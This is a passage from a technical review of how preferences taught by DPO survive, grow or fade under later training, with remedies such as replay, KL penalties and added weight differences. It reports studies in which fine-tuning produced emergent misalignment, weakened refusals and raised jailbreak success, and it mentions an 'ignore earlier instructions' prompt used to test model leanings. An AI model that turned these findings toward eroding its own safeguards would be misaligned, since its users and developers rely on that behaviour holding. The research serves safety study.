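The two persistence figures are therefore nearly the same finding. Plaut found that helpfulness fell along a roughly straight line as safety rose. If both training orders ended at exactly the same point on such a line, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 95% at β = 0.05 and 88% at β = 0.1. The safety pairs had a much stronger effect than the helpfulness pairs, whichever came first.

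### Was the helpfulness training too weak?

Plaut is sceptical that his helpfulness training was ineffective in general, but he hasn't ruled it out. His own scores make it a serious possibility. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22, so the later safety training had no gain to erase. The 11% and 4% figures instead show that earlier helpfulness training did little to protect a model from losing helpfulness during safety training.

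The original models had limited room to improve, since they already scored 2.2 out of 3. The safety-trained models had much more room because their helpfulness had dropped by 0.73 points, yet the second round recovered only 0.14 of that. A second stage that changes so little would leave almost any earlier preference in place.

The way Plaut built the pairs may explain part of this. According to his guide to typical scores, an agent that points out what is missing and offers clear options gets 2 for helpfulness, while one that completes the task unsafely gets 3. A gap of one point was too small to make a pair, so the helpfulness data would rarely have marked the unsafe action as better than the cautious reply. For safety, the cautious reply would typically score 3 and the unsafe action 0 or 1, a large enough gap to make a pair, so the safety data could teach caution directly. Helpfulness training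 even raised safety slightly, from 1.35 to 1.48.

Plaut suggests that several strategies may be about equally helpful, and that safety training moves the model close to a safe strategy and helpfulness training then leaves it there. This is plausible, but he didn't test it. He also argues that the pull towards the reference model can't explain why safety persists, because the first round of training had a similar pull towards the original model and still changed it a lot. That argument assumes that the two sets of preference pairs push the model about equally hard, and the scores are a reason to doubt this.

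The result also depends on the judge. When Qwen 3 32B graded the models, average safety stayed at about 2.5 through the second round, so persistence was roughly 100%. When GPT-5 mini graded them, safety fell from 2.25 to 1.94 at β = 0.05, a persistence of about 72%. The two groups of models were trained on scores from different judges, so the difference may come from the training data as well as the grading. With LoRA matrices of rank 64 instead of 16, average safety persistence was 80% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.1.

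Safety and helpfulness don't have to conflict in these tasks. GPT-5.1, one of the 27 models used to produce the pairs, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness. None of the trained models came close to doing well on both. Training on both goals at once used far fewer pairs, between 2,000 and 3,600, so it wasn't a fair test of whether DPO can teach a model to be both safe and helpful.

The experiment is good evidence that caution can survive a second round of DPO that doesn't reward recklessness, but it doesn't show that caution would survive training on pairs in which the risky action is preferred to the cautious reply.

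### Repeating the same preference

A company that keeps updating a chatbot on user feedback may run DPO many times with roughly the same preferences. In theory, $k$ rounds that each use the previous round's model as the reference have the same optimum as one round with β divided by $k$. In the earlier worked example, which started at 10% support, the optimum at β = 1 is 50% support after the first round, 90% after the second and 98.8% after the third. The KL penalty in each round applies only to the distance from the previous model, so nothing limits the total distance from the original.

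Resetting the reference also restores the strength of the training signal. The weight on a pair, $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$, shrinks as the margin $h$ grows, but a new reference model sets $h$ back to zero. In the earlier example of a single pair at β = 0.1, 1,000 steps against a fixed reference raised $h$ to 21.8. With a reset every 200 steps, each of the five rounds adds 7.9, for a total of 39.5 relative to the original model.

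Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow in this way. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 100 pairs in which the chosen answers showed a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, emotional tone, and the rejected ones came from the original model. Each later round used only 40 to 160 pairs, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected ones from the original. The setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version, although no user compared the answers.

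GPT-4o-mini scored the trait in answers to 12 prompts. When each round of training started from the latest model and used it as the new reference, superstitious optimism grew or held steady in most settings and became extreme in some runs. The mystical tone grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give bad financial advice hardly grew.

Superstitious optimism and misanthropy mostly stayed near their original levels when each round restarted from the original model and also used it as the reference. The one exception was a setup with 600 pairs per round and a learning rate that stayed constant instead of falling. In that setup, superstitious optimism rose slightly and stopped rising after the second round.

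The traits may have failed to grow in the restarted runs partly because the chosen answers barely showed them. In the continued runs for superstitious optimism and the mystical tone, scores stayed near the original model's level after the first round and rose only later. If the first round had as little effect in the restarted runs, each new model learned only a faint version of the trait. A developer who measured the trait after one round could have concluded that training had no effect, even though later rounds would amplify it.

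Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on documents it had written itself, without restarts or rejected answers, and found no significant growth in superstitious optimism. Continuing from the last model therefore isn't enough on its own, and the comparison with rejected answers seems to matter. The chosen and rejected answers don't need to differ much, because superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier instead of the original.

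The continued and restarted runs differed in both their starting weights and their reference model. A run that continued from the latest weights but kept the original model as its reference would show how much resetting the reference contributes. In rounds this short, the margin may stay small enough that the reset has little effect, and most of the growth may come from carrying the weights forward.

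The most amplified models became less useful. Many still scored high for coherence, but in the mystical-tone example, sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. Coherence broke down in some runs with low β and many pairs, and in runs with high learning rates. Users might reject a model well before that point, which would end the cycle. The DPO experiments used only one 4-billion-parameter model, so they show that this kind of growth is possible, but not how quickly it would happen in a commercial chatbot.

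### Lowering β after a first round

Repeated training can also affect abilities that the preference pairs weren't meant to change. Pollanen used DPO to train two groups of models from the pretrained Mistral 7B. One group was trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at β = 0.01 for another 200. If only the final β mattered, the two groups should have ended up alike.

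Pollanen tested them with short problems, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The score is the correct answer's log-probability minus the incorrect answer's, adjusted for length, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

| Test | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
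| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Logic and output format didn't return to the level that training at a β of 0.01 alone produced. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a system whose state depends on its past as well as its current conditions. He concludes that training at a high β causes losses that remain after β comes down, and compares them to the way metal hardens when bent.

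The experiment doesn't establish this, because the second group trained for twice as long. The extra 200 steps may have caused the losses, whatever the value of β. A third group trained at 0.01 for 400 steps would have separated the two explanations, but Pollanen doesn't report one.

There is also little reason to expect lowering β to reverse a change, because a lower β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model without adding any incentive to move back. If the second run used the first run's output as its reference, the two runs would in theory be equivalent to a single run at β = 0.0067, which would move the model further from the original than either setting alone.

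The results are also narrow. The tests included only three problems on logic, four on format and two on resisting false claims. Pollanen ran the comparison only on Mistral 7B, whose scores in his other tests varied far more between seeds than those of Llama 2 7B. The false-claims test comes closest to measuring a value, and its result was not statistically significant. The study supports repeating capability tests after every round of DPO, but it provides very little evidence about whether values can return.

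### Opposing opinions in one dataset

Preference data often contain disagreement, because different people wrote or rated the answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the balance between two groups' opinions and varied the training method. They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and kept questions to which two groups most often gave different answers. This left 200 questions for groups divided by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion.

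Each question in the training portion had 25 rewordings. The researchers made 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained pretrained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths:

- SFT only
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

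In the first set of experiments, only the final stage used the chosen mixture, and any earlier stages used balanced data. The main measure, the agreement score, is the share of answers that match the first group's most common answer, out of all answers that match either group's. A score of 50% means no leaning toward either group.

On questions covered by the training data, all five paths amplified the majority opinion. When 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, for example, more than 70% of the model's answers matched theirs. On questions outside the training data, the models also moved towards the majority, but less strongly, and this shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers.

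Part of the amplification could come from how the researchers recorded answers. They took the option with the highest probability, so a model that gave the Democratic option a 70% chance on every question would be recorded as choosing it 100% of the time. But Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they used the full probabilities. DPO's loss would be expected to produce this amplification, as in the earlier example where a 70–30 split on length led to long answers almost every time.

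Training paths ending in GRPO amplified the majority least. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, although their answers still followed the balance of the data. It persisted with full fine-tuning, when general task data was mixed in, and when training started from instruction-tuned models.

These results come from forced choices. SFT had taught the models to reply with an option's number, and the researchers compared only the probabilities of those numbers. A model that always picks the Democratic option on gun control might still write a balanced essay about it in conversation. The experiment shows how training affects a measured leaning, but not how often users would notice it.

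### Removing a leaning

Liu and colleagues then tested whether more training could remove an existing leaning. They trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, one on each mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then trained each copy further on each of the 11 mixtures.

A second round of SFT removed the leaning from every copy when the new data was roughly balanced, with 40% to 60% of answers from each party. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. A strongly partisan copy moved to the middle only when a clear majority of pairs favoured the other party.

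The DPO loss explains this. Suppose half the pairs favour the Democratic answer and half the Republican one. The average push on the margin $h$ is then $\beta(0.5 - \sigma(\beta h))$. DPO normally uses the starting model as its reference, so $h$ starts at zero and so does the push. Balanced pairs therefore leave the model as partisan as it was. SFT on balanced answers, however, has its optimum at 50%, so it pulls a partisan model towards the middle.

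The same reasoning gives the share of opposing pairs or answers that would bring a model to 50% at the optimum:

| Starting leaning | SFT | DPO at β = 0.1 | DPO at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 99% | 50% | 61% | 91% |

A real training run would need a larger majority than this, because it usually stops before reaching the optimum. The pattern still matches the experiment, in which stronger leanings required more opposing pairs.

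A simple way to test this explanation directly would be to train the same partisan model on the same balanced pairs, but with a neutral model as the reference. The margin would then start above zero for the favoured party, and DPO should slowly pull the model back to neutral. Liu and colleagues don't report this test.

This part of the study shows that later SFT replaces a leaning learned through earlier SFT, while later DPO builds on it. It doesn't directly show that later SFT removes a leaning learned through DPO, because none of the five paths puts SFT after DPO. There is no obvious reason in the loss why SFT would affect a leaning from DPO differently, but a DPO-trained model may be much more confident, which could slow the change.

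### Why the order of methods matters

Two rounds of DPO would have the same optimum in either order, but order matters when the methods differ. DPO after SFT adds to whatever SFT taught, whereas SFT after DPO pulls the model towards the new answers and, with enough training on the same questions, would overwrite the old preference.

GRPO also depends on the starting model in another way, because it can learn only from answers the current model writes. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers per question. Only about 8% of the groups of eight will contain a different answer. In the rest, every answer gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. If DPO has already raised the answer's share to 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups will contain a different one.

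Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why amplification was weakest when GRPO came after DPO but remained strong when DPO came after GRPO. DPO had made the models very confident in their answers, which supports the explanation. Too little variety could also explain why, for some partisan models, no mixture of data in a path with GRPO brought the model back to the middle. To test the idea, they would need to give GRPO both answers to every question and see whether the effect of order disappeared.

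Only the explanation for repeated DPO is supported by an experiment that changed the supposed cause. When Roe and colleagues restarted the model, the growth mostly stopped. The other explanations fit the results but rest on theory or on comparisons that changed several things at once. In Plaut's experiment, there may be little effect of order to explain.

### Leanings that training has reversed

Two models that give the same answers can respond differently to further training. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had gone through two or three training stages and fine-tuned them further on answers from the party opposing the one each model favoured. They then counted how many of the answers that originally matched the favoured party had flipped.

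| Leaning after the first stage | Final leaning | Flipped, two stages | Flipped, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 20% | 25% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 26% | 28% |
| neutral | Democratic | 29% | 41% |
| neutral | Republican | 36% | 44% |
| Republican | Democratic | 37% | 83% |
| Democratic | Republican | 35% | 62% |

After the extra fine-tuning, leanings that the models had kept since the first stage flipped in 20–28% of cases, while leanings that later training had reversed flipped in 35–83%. The fine-tuning moved these reversed models back towards the party they had first favoured, so some of the original leaning may have survived the later training. This would fit the idea that later preference training often outweighs an old preference without erasing it.

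A model's history may not be the whole reason, however. Any model with an agreement score above 60% counted as Democratic, so models with the same label could differ in confidence. Those that kept their leaning had received one-sided data from the start and may have been more confident than those that had changed sides. Comparing models whose answer probabilities match, not just their party labels, would show whether history itself matters. Models that had moved only from a leaning to neutral showed no clear pattern, with flip rates between 26% and 84%.

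By contrast, when a prompt told the models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched in 10–58% of cases. Models with a clear leaning after the first stage switched in at most 14%, even if later training had reversed that leaning. A model that resists persuasion in a conversation may therefore still be easy to retrain.

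### Leanings in another model's answers

Training data can carry a preference even if every question in it is about something else. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a large "teacher" model, a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposite leanings, such as one Democratic and one Republican. The teachers answered 5,000 questions each from three sets that contain no opinion surveys: WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths).

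The researchers then used these answers to fine-tune three smaller models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. On average, the students differed from each other in the same direction as their teachers did, for every question set, every student model and every type of teacher. The effect also appeared on survey questions that the teachers hadn't seen in training. It was largest for teachers trained with SFT followed by GRPO, and smallest for those trained with SFT followed by DPO.

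MMLU includes some questions about politics and moral disputes, which may partly explain the MMLU result. School maths is a cleaner test because its problems have almost nothing to do with party, education or religion. The result resembles the rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3, where a preference also came from the models that wrote the answers and not from anything visible in the text.

This makes it harder for a developer fine-tuning a DPO-trained model to tell unrelated data from data that carries its own preferences. Maths solutions written by another model may look neutral but still push the model being fine-tuned towards the other model's opinions. Reading the examples may not reveal this, so the developer would need to test the leanings of both models, before and after training.

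## Ways to keep the trained preferences

A user can protect a DPO-trained model's preferences during later fine-tuning or repair them afterwards, and the original developer can try to make them harder to lose. Mixing a little old or general data into the new training looks the most promising. A KL penalty can also work but may stop the model from learning an unusual task, and using LoRA alone doesn't guarantee that the preferences will survive. Most of the evidence concerns refusals and other safety behaviour, so it is less clear how well these remedies would preserve a style or an opinion.

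### Mixing in old data

Replay, which means training on some of the old preference pairs alongside the new data, helps restore the margin $h$ when it shrinks, whereas the SFT loss does not. The joint methods of Fernando and colleagues work the same way.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, use replay to teach a model a series of preference datasets. They keep old pairs in a buffer of fixed size and mix them with each new dataset. After each round, they add a random 20% of the new pairs and drop the oldest ones if the buffer is full. They also change the loss to

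$$-\big(1-\sigma(\beta h)\big)^2 \log \sigma(\beta h)$$

so that training spends less effort on pairs the model has already learned. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 10 gets about a fifth of the push it would get from DPO, and a pair with a margin of 30 gets less than 1%. New pairs also learn more slowly at first, with about 60% of the usual push at a margin of zero.

Replay works as intended only if $h$ still measures the change from the model before the old preference was trained. If the DPO model becomes the new reference, replay acts like another round of DPO and strengthens the preference instead of just maintaining it.

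Li and colleagues report that their full method, which also filters the weight updates, preserves preferences better than existing methods across six datasets. All six were preference datasets, so the result doesn't cover later SFT on contracts or maths. Dropping the oldest pairs is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to keep the preference trained first.

People who download a finished model often don't have its preference pairs, but they can mix in ordinary examples of good behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on a harder problem than unrelated fine-tuning. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on subtly harmful advice or insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers on other subjects too. In some runs, they added 5% of harmless requests with helpful answers.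 These are the percentages of malicious answers to general questions afterwards:

| Harmful training data | No remedy | KL penalty | 5% general data | 5% with the original model's answers | 5% selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

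The fourth remedy needs only prompts and the original model, so a law firm could use it without access to preference data. For the last remedy, the researchers chose answers that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model, then removed refusals. To protect a DPO preference, a user could similarly choose answers that are much more probable under the DPO model than under the instruction-tuned model, although the study didn't test this.

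Each figure comes from a single run. Incoherent answers didn't count as malicious, and they made up between 13% and 26% of answers with general data mixed in, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty. Training on 5% more data takes only about 5% more computation.

### A penalty for moving away from the DPO model

A KL penalty needs no old data. The user adds to the SFT loss a measure of how far the model has moved from the DPO model:

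$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the DPO model gives brief answers 80% of the time, but only 10% of the answers in the new data are brief. The coefficient $\lambda$ determines the best compromise:

| λ | Brief answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |

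A value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret unless you know whether the code sums or averages each term. If it averages the SFT loss over tokens but sums the penalty, the penalty's effective weight can be hundreds of times larger than $\lambda$.

The penalty discourages every change in the answers to the new prompts, including the changes the user wants. Kaczér and colleagues showed this with algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. The model solved 30–38% of them after ordinary SFT but at most 1% with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, however, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers to the Faroese questions came from a supplied passage, so the original model may have given them a higher probability than the answers to the altered algebra.

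The usual penalty is also indirect, because it compares the models on the new data, not on the prompts where the preference matters. Applying it to a sample of old prompts might protect the preference while leaving the model freer to learn the new task.

### Six fine-tuning objectives compared

The broadest comparison comes from Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*. They fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using up to 800,000 tokens. They compared six objectives:

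- ordinary SFT
- SFT with a KL penalty towards the starting model
- DPO
- ORPO, which combines SFT on the chosen answer with a term that favours it over the rejected one
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a label such as "safe" before each prompt
- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with the request

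They then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded, and how often the model agreed with statements expressing narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism.

The differences depended on the amount of training. At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded about equally often under every objective. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, they became clearly more successful after SFT and DPO, and were least successful after ORPO. Agreement with the personality statements rose noticeably only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The rise was largest under SFT, and inoculation prompting did little to prevent it. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no measurable change.

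A short run may therefore need no special objective. But in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning every weight on 100 examples removed most refusals, so the token counts shouldn't be treated as safe limits for other kinds of training.

The evidence for the KL penalty is also weaker than the paper suggests. These are the average jailbreak success rates for Llama 3.1 8B over all training budgets, in percent:

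| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

On maths, the KL penalty did worst and SFT second best. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the penalty limits the damage, especially as the objectives supposedly began at similar levels. In the other three subjects, the differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are nearly two points. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, which may have been too small to matter. Support for the claim comes mainly from the personality results.

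ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data, because its rejected answers included unsafe ones. It therefore resembled SFT with safety pairs mixed in. DPO used similar pairs but didn't give the same protection, which suggests that the SFT term also mattered. (The DPO loss printed in the paper has no reference model, so if the code matched it, nothing held the model near its starting point.)

The protection also came with lower accuracy. After training on 800,000 tokens of maths, ORPO reached 60.0% accuracy with a jailbreak success rate of 8.7%, while inoculation prompting reached 73.5% with 9.3%. A 13.5-point loss in accuracy is large for a 0.6-point reduction in jailbreak success.

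### Restricting the update with LoRA

All of these runs used LoRA of rank 16, so restricting the update didn't prevent the model from changing. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments in which a much smaller update, LoRA of rank one applied to only a few layers, was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Refusals did last longer under LoRA in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, though LoRA may not have been the only reason.

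A more dependable advantage of LoRA is that the user can undo it. Because the original weights stay frozen, switching off the added matrices recovers the DPO model exactly. The user can also multiply the update by 0.8 or 0.6 and test whether a weaker version keeps enough of both the new skill and the old preference. LoRA also reduces the memory needed for a KL penalty, since the same network with the added matrices switched off can serve as the reference model.

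### Running DPO again

If later training has weakened a preference, the user can repeat DPO on the original pairs. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways to restore refusals and found DPO the most effective in most cases, though it reduced general ability, most clearly in Llama 3.1. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "Rehearsal DPO" stage for abilities that earlier stages had weakened, using pairs on maths, safety, science and other subjects.

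The effect of repeating DPO depends on the reference model. Suppose that DPO raised the log-odds of a trait by 4 and later training removed 1. With the weakened model as the reference, adding another 4 brings the total to 7, well above the original 4. With the original instruction-tuned model as the reference, the margin starts at 3 and the optimum is the same as in the first run. Repeating DPO can also affect other preferences. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* reports that a new round can weaken, redistribute or strengthen preferences trained earlier, depending on how the goals relate, how strong the training signals are and the order of training.

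#### Preferences in a new domain

Repeating DPO on the old pairs may not be enough if users now ask about something else. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how well preferences about summaries of informal Reddit posts carried over to news articles. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and used GPT-5 nano to compare its summaries with reference summaries. The table shows win rates in percent.

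| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT on news, then DPO on Reddit | 67.8 | 56.8 |
| SFT on news, then SFT and DPO on Reddit | 91.9 | 65.6 |
| SFT and DPO on a teacher's news summaries | 95.8 | 78.5 |

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit, where it was trained, and by 22 on news, so almost three quarters of the improvement carried over. They conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain because its win rate is 32 points lower on news, but the pretrained model already had a gap of 29 points. GRPO's gap is much smaller only because it does worse on Reddit.

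The order of training also mattered. SFT on news, followed by SFT and DPO on Reddit, gave better results in both domains than the same training without the news. A developer who knows the eventual domain could therefore teach it before DPO. But no run put news SFT after DPO, so the study doesn't measure how much of a DPO preference such training removes.

Making preference pairs in the new domain worked best. A larger teacher model summarised news articles, and the researchers used its summaries as the chosen answers and the original summaries as the rejected ones. To check that the teacher's quality wasn't the whole explanation, they also had it summarise Reddit posts. Training on the Reddit pairs gave a news win rate of 62.9%, compared with 78.5% for the news pairs. The method needs little data, since a tenth of the news pairs still gave 77.1%.

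The main drawback was that the summaries became less varied. On a measure of how much summaries of the same text differ in meaning, the model scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit and less than 0.1 with the teacher's news pairs. The summaries began to follow a template, opening with "The article discusses" and ending with what the article recommends. SFT on the teacher's summaries also had a win rate of 83.4%, higher than SFT followed by DPO, so DPO wasn't necessary for the gain.

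In a separate test on harmful requests about violence, DPO undid some of the safety that SFT had given OLMo 3 7B. After SFT on a teacher's answers, 95.6% of the model's responses were safe. The researchers then ran DPO with the same kind of teacher answers as the chosen ones, and the rate fell to 63.1%. Llama's rate stayed above 95%. Likelihood displacement could explain OLMo's drop. A user who repeats DPO should therefore test the model's behaviour and not rely on the margins.

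### Adding back the weight difference

A user with the checkpoints from just before and just after DPO can try to restore a preference without any training. The difference between their weights records everything that DPO changed:

$$\delta = \theta_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{restored}} = \theta_{\mathrm{later}} + \gamma\,\delta$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{later}}$ contains the weights after later fine-tuning, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the difference to add. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) proposed this method for restoring safety. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) computes the same kind of difference for a model trained with a variant of DPO.

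Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (0, 0) before DPO and (2, 0) after it, so $\delta$ is (2, 0). Later training on a new skill moves them to (1.5, 3), which undoes a quarter of the DPO change. Adding $0.25\,\delta$ gives (2, 3), which restores the preference and keeps the new skill. Adding all of $\delta$ gives (3.5, 3), which overshoots because most of the DPO change was still there.

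In a real model, later training may weaken the preference by changing weights that DPO never changed. Adding $\delta$ then offsets the loss without undoing the changes that caused it. The user therefore has to try several values of $\gamma$ and measure both the preference and performance on the new task each time.

*Geometry of Values* (2026) tested whether weight differences can carry a preference between two values. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the difference preserved at least 93% of the performance of full fine-tuning for one pair of values and at least 80% for two others. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it preserved at least 98% for two pairs and 85% for the third, with the lower result only in Hindi. Scaling the difference by a factor of about 0.3 to 0.8 worked best. This is good evidence that adding weight differences can change which value a model favours, but the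 experiment didn't restore a preference that unrelated fine-tuning had weakened.

The difference also carries the side effects of training. *LSSF* (2026) finds that part of a safety difference harms performance on general tasks, and adds back only a low-rank part of the difference. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains one model with DPO on the preferred behaviour and another on the behaviour to avoid, then subtracts the second model's weights from the first's. Changes common to both runs cancel out, so the result should capture the preference with fewer side effects, but the method requires a second training run.

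### Teaching a trait in more than one stage

A developer can also try to make a preference more durable before release. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) taught each trait twice, first with DPO and then with SFT. They gave 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one, to each of the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

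For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They gave these to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered a set of prompts in character. Its answers became the chosen ones, and the student model's ordinary answers to the same prompts became the rejected ones. The researchers then trained the student model on these pairs with DPO at β = 0.1, using LoRA of rank 64, and added a KL penalty and a small SFT term on the chosen answers.

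The DPO-trained model then generated its own training data for the SFT stage. It answered ten prompts about its character, such as a request for a biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained the model on these 12,000 transcripts for one epoch and merged the LoRA updates from both stages.

This SFT stage strengthened the preferences that unrelated fine-tuning can weaken, because its data came from a model that already had the trait.

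To test how firmly the models held their characters, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the 11 characters from an answer. In one test, they told the models to drop any role-play and respond naturally. Models that had been through both stages stayed in character more reliably than those with DPO alone, and far more reliably than models that had only a prompt describing the character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means it identified every character correctly.

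| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The SFT stage clearly helped, but it also gave the models more training on the trait. To show that the change of method mattered, the researchers would need to compare the SFT stage with an equal amount of extra DPO, or with SFT on ordinary answers in character.

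They report little loss of general ability except in the malicious character, whose instructions encouraged misleading answers. This is mostly right, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% for two benevolent characters. The same two models improved by more than ten points on a commonsense test.

The choice of traits may matter too, since the models Liu and colleagues trained did better on this kind of test when their values had similar persona vectors.

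All these tests changed the conversation, not the weights, so they can't show whether the characters would survive further fine-tuning. The partisan models resisted a change of party in conversation but changed when retrained, which is a reason to test this separately. Leanings kept since the first stage of training were more stable, which gives some indirect support for teaching a trait early and repeating it. A direct test would fine-tune the DPO-only and two-stage models on the same unrelated data and compare how much of their characters remained.

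### A test before release

A developer can test persistence with one extra model and some patience. Suppose DPO has taught a booking assistant to ask for a missing date instead of guessing one. The developer takes the model from before DPO as a control and gives both models the same later training. At several points, both models handle the same 400 new requests with missing details. These results are invented:

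| Later training examples | Asks, with DPO | Asks, without DPO | Difference in points | Share of the original difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 40 | 100% |
| 100 | 68% | 31% | 37 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 37% | 24 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 50% | 6 | 15% |

Without the control, the developer would see the rate fall from 70% to 56% and calculate a persistence of 26/40, or 65%. But the control reached 50% without DPO, so the later data must have taught some of the same behaviour. Only six points of the final rate can be credited to DPO, and with one answer per request, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points if the two sets of answers are independent. Results can also vary between training runs, so the developer should repeat the later training with different random seeds.

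To choose a remedy, the developer repeats the later training with each one and measures both the asking rate and performance on the new task. Replay is probably worthwhile if it keeps the asking rate at 68% and lowers booking accuracy by one point, but a KL penalty that keeps the rate at 69% and lowers accuracy by ten points probably isn't. Replay also needs its own control, because training on the old pairs can produce the preference from scratch. If the model that skipped DPO also reaches 68% with the same replay, the original DPO stage made no lasting difference to the rate.

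The developer should also measure traits that DPO wasn't meant to teach, because keeping a mistaken preference is harmful. Replaying OLMo 3's preference pairs could preserve its tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. A KL penalty or an added weight difference could also preserve this tendency, along with any excess length or loss of variety in the model's responses. If the developer finds an unwanted trait, they should either correct the preference data and retrain from the checkpoint before DPO, or use the later training to remove the trait.
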